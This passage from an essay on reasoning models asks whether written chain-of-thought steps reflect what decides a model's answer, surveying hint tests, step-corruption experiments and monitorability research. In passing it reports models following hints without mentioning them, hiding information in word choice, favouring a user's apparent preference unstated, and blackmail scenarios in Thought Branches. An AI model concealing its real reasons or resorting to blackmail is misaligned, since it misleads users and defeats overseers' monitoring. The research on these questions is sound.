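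Prompts still need to include what a field requires. In the painting dispute, a capable model can probably work out the order in which to check the letters, since that is a matter of process. But the rule that a withdrawal takes effect only on arrival is a requirement, and a model that doesn't know it won't find it by reasoning for longer. Under OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5, the rule would belong in the prompt as a constraint. The same goes for where to find hedge fund filings, and for the two patent requirements that Jiang, Sun and Goetz left out.

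Worked examples often both demonstrate reasoning and state rules. The contract lawyer's example about the boat shows the model how to argue and gives it a rule on acceptances. Someone who deletes the example because the model already knows how to argue should keep the rule as a separate sentence.

There seems to be no published test of worked examples on GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models, so the advice on them rests on results from o1-preview and smaller models from 2024. The evidence on stating requirements is a little newer. GPT-5.5 did better with curated skill files, and GPT-5.4 did better with an outline that set out the legal test. In the insider trading study, however, bare headings lowered most reasoning models' grades.

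None of these studies tested a field's rules separately from the reasoning steps. A direct test would give one current model the same cases with only the rules, only the steps, both, and neither. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI gives no figures for the prompts it suggests and tells developers to evaluate them on their own work.

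## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Developers now advise users to let a reasoning model choose its own approach, and an expert outline lowered most such models' grades on insider trading cases. Whether the steps a model writes for itself are its genuine reasoning depends on whether "genuine" means that the steps are valid, that they influence the answer, or that the method carries over to new cases.

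### Three meanings of genuine reasoning

In an invented case, a city's housing rules let a tenant end a lease early if the heating stays broken for more than 14 days after written notice. Ms Okafor gives written notice on 1 March, and the landlord repairs the heating 19 days later, on 20 March, so she may end the lease. Three models all answer "yes" when asked whether she may.

Model A writes that the repair took 19 days, which is more than 14, so the tenant may leave. These steps are valid, but if someone changes "19 days" to "4 days" in them, the model still answers "yes". It also answers "yes" in a new case where the repair took 3 days, because it decides every case in the tenant's favor.

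Model B writes that March is a cold month, so she may leave. Changing "cold" to "warm" changes the answer to "no", so the steps influence the answer, but they are invalid because the rules don't mention the weather. The method also fails in the next case, about a two-day repair in January.

Model C writes that the tenant may leave because the landlord was rude. This step is irrelevant, and deleting it doesn't change the answer. Yet the model answers hundreds of new cases correctly, with other dates and forms of notice, because it works out the number of days without writing it down.

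Reading the steps can show whether they are valid. Testing whether they influence the answer requires an experiment that changes them, and testing whether the method works on other cases requires new cases. Steps are faithful to the degree that they reflect what determined the answer. Influence alone doesn't make them faithful, because they can affect an answer and still leave out something that affected it more. The studies that compare experts' text with models' text mostly scored final answers or graded the writing, so they provide little evidence about influence or faithfulness. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote fuller analyses of human rights cases with an expert's outline but did not predict the outcomes any better.

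### What a better score can show

If a model scores higher with its own plan than with an expert's, the plan may reflect how the model reasons, but it could also have raised the score for other reasons. Yu, Lin and colleagues came close to the first explanation when they suggested that the insider trading outline interfered with reasoning models' own way of working.

Two chains of thought with the same argument can work differently, and familiar wording is one reason. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models, had another model reword the first part of each, and let the original model continue. The rewording lowered accuracy, although it was meant to keep the content and the researchers checked 100 examples by hand. It had removed expressions of doubt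 such as "wait", which often come before a correction. Those words may be part of the reasoning, so style and reasoning are hard to separate completely.

A model's own text may also help because it is longer and more detailed, as GPT-4's medical explanations were, or because it uses a layout the model can easily reproduce.

A better score shows that a text helps the model, but not how closely the text matches the model's reasoning. If scores measured that match, a model would always do best with its own paths. But Qwen3-8B did better with a larger model's solutions in short prompts, and agents gained about as much from another model's skill file as from their own. GPT-3.5 also did almost as well after explaining wrong answers as after explaining right ones, and an argument for a wrong answer is very unlikely to be how it reaches the right one.

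The insider trading results also don't support the opposite inference, that a model whose grade falls by 30 points with the outline must have been imitating a pattern from its training. The losses have more ordinary explanations, such as DeepSeek-R1 treating the six headings as a complete list and leaving out the evidence, which a lawyer with the same instructions might also do. The inference assumes that anyone who understands the subject could work under any sensible headings. By that reasoning, the small Llama model would be a genuine reasoner because its grade rose by 30 points with the outline, and DeepSeek-R1 would not be one.

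*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating how people think through a problem step by step is a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. The argument is persuasive about whether the written steps influence the answer, since a model can copy the form of a calculation and still need the result. It doesn't settle whether the method would work on problems unlike those in the training text.

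### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples need valid reasoning to help a model. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version takes the difference of 10 between the sisters' chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The researchers rewrote the reasoning in every example this way. They also tried valid steps in scrambled order, and steps about unrelated things with unrelated numbers. The table gives text-davinci-002's percentage of correct answers on 800 GSM8K problems.

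| Reasoning in the worked examples | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (bare answers) | 15.4 |
| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid | 39.5 |
| Scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that examples with invalid reasoning kept over 80% of the performance achieved with valid reasoning. But the model scored 15.4% with no reasoning in the examples, so invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain from valid reasoning. Validity also made a difference. Only one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 problems, and it was the valid one on 134 of them, far more than the half expected by chance.

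The model did not copy the bad logic in the examples. When it reached a right answer, its own steps were nearly always sound. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned little about arithmetic from the examples, but it is not evidence against the steps the model wrote itself. The model could already do the arithmetic, and the examples mainly showed it what sort of text to produce.

### Influences that the steps leave out

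A chain of thought can look sound and omit what decided the answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Turpin and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought justified it on other grounds and did not mention the bias.

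Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that the models often followed a hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes such a test. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If a model judge finds no mention of the hint in the chain of thought, the chain counts as unfaithful.

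Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with three small models from Meta and Google. By this measure, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful for every model, test and type of hint. But they argue that many of these chains are only incomplete, because a short text can't describe everything in a large computation. When they replaced the flagged chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so the steps were affecting those answers even though they left out the hint.

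They also had each model answer the same questions many times. With 16 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90% of the questions. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would produce about the same result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89). Someone reading a single chain would still usually see no mention of the hint. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

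*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports different results for newer models. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in both its thinking text and its visible answer in about 32% of cases, only in its thinking text in 55.4%, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The thinking text therefore acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer in only about a third. The contrast with Zaman and Srivastava's results shows that no single percentage can describe how faithful chains of thought are, but it doesn't prove that models have improved, because the models, hints and judging all differ between the two studies.

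### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Hint tests show what a chain of thought leaves out. To test whether the steps it includes affect the answer, Lanham and colleagues changed those steps, using a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic and eight multiple-choice tests. In one experiment, they cut each chain short after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, and had the model answer from what was left each time.

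In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the chain, and the first model wrote the rest. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the first model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it picked 4.67%.

The table shows five of the tests. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or added a mistake.

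| Test | Correct without steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On school science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with written steps as without them. The steps changed more than 60% of its answers on algebra problems. They also changed many answers on LogiQA but hardly improved the score, so steps can influence answers without making them much more accurate.

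Lanham and colleagues also found no gain from replacing the steps with rows of dots, and almost no loss from rewording them. So the gain from written steps did not come from extra computation alone or from information hidden in the phrasing, at least for this model. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because a more capable model more often gets the answer without the steps.

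The form of the steps also affects how much the answer depends on them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), models split a question into smaller ones and answered those first. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought.

Tests like these can be misleading when the chain ends with the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small models complete solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. When he corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%, which made it look as if the important reasoning happened at the end. After he removed only the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%. He then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the percentage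 of correct answers.

| Solution given to the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right answer line | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong steps, right answer line | 95 | 99 |
| Right steps, wrong answer line | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer line | 2 | 5 |

These models mostly copied the last line, although correct steps made them somewhat less likely to copy a wrong one. Larger models copied the wrong line less often. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time.

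Garcia's criticism applies most to studies that corrupt a step and leave the original ending in place. In Lanham and colleagues' experiment with mistakes, the model wrote a new ending, so it had no original answer to copy. The criticism applies more to their cutting experiment, because their chains nearly always stated the answer in the final steps.

### Interventions on reasoning models

Reasoning models can detect a mistake in their steps and go back. von Recum and colleagues tested this on 600 competition problems that all nine of their models had solved. They edited each chain at five points in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the model continue eight times from each edit. The models nearly always recovered, though some kinds of noise more than tripled the length of the chain. Edits near the beginning did more harm,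 and larger models recovered more reliably.

A model's recovery from a planted mistake is ambiguous evidence about whether its written steps influence its answer. The model may not be using the steps at all, or it may be checking them. The extra length and the frequent expressions of doubt after an edit suggest checking. Recovery was also easier because every model could already solve the chosen problems.

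Inserted text has much larger effects when there is no correct answer to recover. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers chose something that a model included in over 99% of its answers, then inserted a hint against it into the model's reasoning. After that, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 included it about 26% of the time with an extreme hint and 44% with a plausible one.

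A model's answer can also conflict with what it writes about an inserted step. According to *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a model sometimes rejects the step in words but still changes its answer. Conversely, in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers added a correct solution to a model's reasoning as if the model had written it, and in some cases the model still almost always gave a wrong answer.

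Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided inserting anything. They stopped a chain of thought before and after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. The importance of a step a, coming after the text s, is its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the probability of reaching the model's original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after step a is added. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible error. The remark about the problem's setup had no effect, but the one about a point's coordinates exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

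With 50 attempts and a probability near one half, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point jump at a single step could easily be noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for changes that lasted over the following steps. They called a step consequential if they were 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 points. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. Nearly every chain on the hardest competition problems had at least one such step, while chains on GSM8K had them less often.

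They then combined this method with a hint. Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, judged 100 everyday moral disputes in which most readers had found the author in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains contained a consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of its chains contained such a step. The other chains could still have been readable, but their steps did not decide the answer.

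Model judges were poor at identifying from the text which steps affected the answer, especially when the answer was right. Du and colleagues did not test human experts, but their results suggest that people who read a model's legal analysis may be wrong to assume that the most impressive paragraph determined its conclusion.

Du and colleagues take one conclusion too far. With thinking mode, the share of chains already likely to succeed at the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and they take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began. But a high probability at the first step shows only that the model will reliably reach the answer after writing the remaining steps. Someone starting a long division can be almost certain to finish it correctly without yet knowing the result. Du and colleagues themselves point out that a step can be logically necessary and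 still have no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

### The case that written steps do real work

The best evidence comes from problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. Qwen2.5-3B answered 6% of Garcia's GSM8K questions correctly from the question alone and 96% when it also had the reasoning without the answer line. The model clearly used the reasoning, though it didn't have to do all the work itself because the text still contained arithmetic results.

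There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought extends the range of problems that a transformer, the usual design of language model, can solve. Garcia notes that the proof does not show that a given chain uses this added power.

Answers also change as a chain goes on. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how reasoning models read words such as "some", which people often take to mean "some but not all". The model EXAONE-Deep accepted that reading in 61.5% of cases when the researchers cut off its thinking after 128 tokens, but in 17.9% by the end of its thinking. This change suggests that the model was not just justifying an answer it had settled on before it began.

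None of this shows that the steps disclose everything that matters. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write in order to compute the answer, even though the words don't reflect the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words. The steps can still be useful in the second and third cases, but not in the first. Each case needs a different test (hints for the first, altered steps for the second and rewording for the third), and Davies and Bearman say no single test detects all three.

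A useful chain can also be incomplete in more ordinary ways. A model might need every written step to work through a contract dispute correctly, but resolve the one doubtful point in favour of whichever party the user seems to prefer. The written analysis would then influence the answer without mentioning that the user's apparent preference did too.

Newer models also need written steps for fewer problems. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, compared with earlier models, GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought and its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. Most of the experiments above used much smaller models, so they may overstate how much the newest models depend on their written steps.

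### Changing one decisive step

Research on prompts compares authors but rarely checks whether the answer depends on the steps. Research on faithfulness changes the steps but almost always uses text that a model wrote. One experiment could connect them:

1. Choose cases that the model can't answer reliably without reasoning, each with one step that decides the outcome.
2. Have an expert and the model each write a correct path for every case, with similar length and layout and no line stating the answer.
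3. Change the decisive step in both paths in the same way, and remove any later steps that depend on it.
4. Give the model each version, let it finish, and count how often its answer changes to the one that the altered step implies.

In the painting dispute, the decisive step is that a withdrawal takes effect when it reaches the buyer. The researchers would alter this step so that a withdrawal takes effect when the seller posts it, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". As a control, they would also change an irrelevant detail, such as the painting's price.

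If the model followed the altered step equally often in both paths, who wrote the steps would make no difference to how much they influence the answer. If it followed the altered step more often in the path it wrote itself, familiar wording could still be the reason, so a third model should also reword both sets of steps. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 70% would require about 350 cases per author, if the two sets of results are independent.

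*Thought Branches* (2025) shows why the altered step has to fit the reasoning around it. In tests of whether a model would resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing, handwritten sentences inserted into its chain of thought had little effect and often read as out of place. Sentences the model produced at that same point had a much larger effect. But sentences the model had written in other contexts also had little effect, so whether a sentence fit its context probably mattered more than whether the model wrote it.

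No published experiment seems to do all this. Garcia's comes closest. He had Qwen2.5-3B solve 300 GSM8K problems, kept the 147 it got right, and put a wrong answer line after the model's own steps. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, compared with 63% when it came after ready-made solutions. Chance could explain the gap, but the samples are too small to rule out a true difference of up to about 15 points. The ready-made solutions were also school arithmetic that needed no expert, and Garcia changed the stated answer rather than a step that leads to it.
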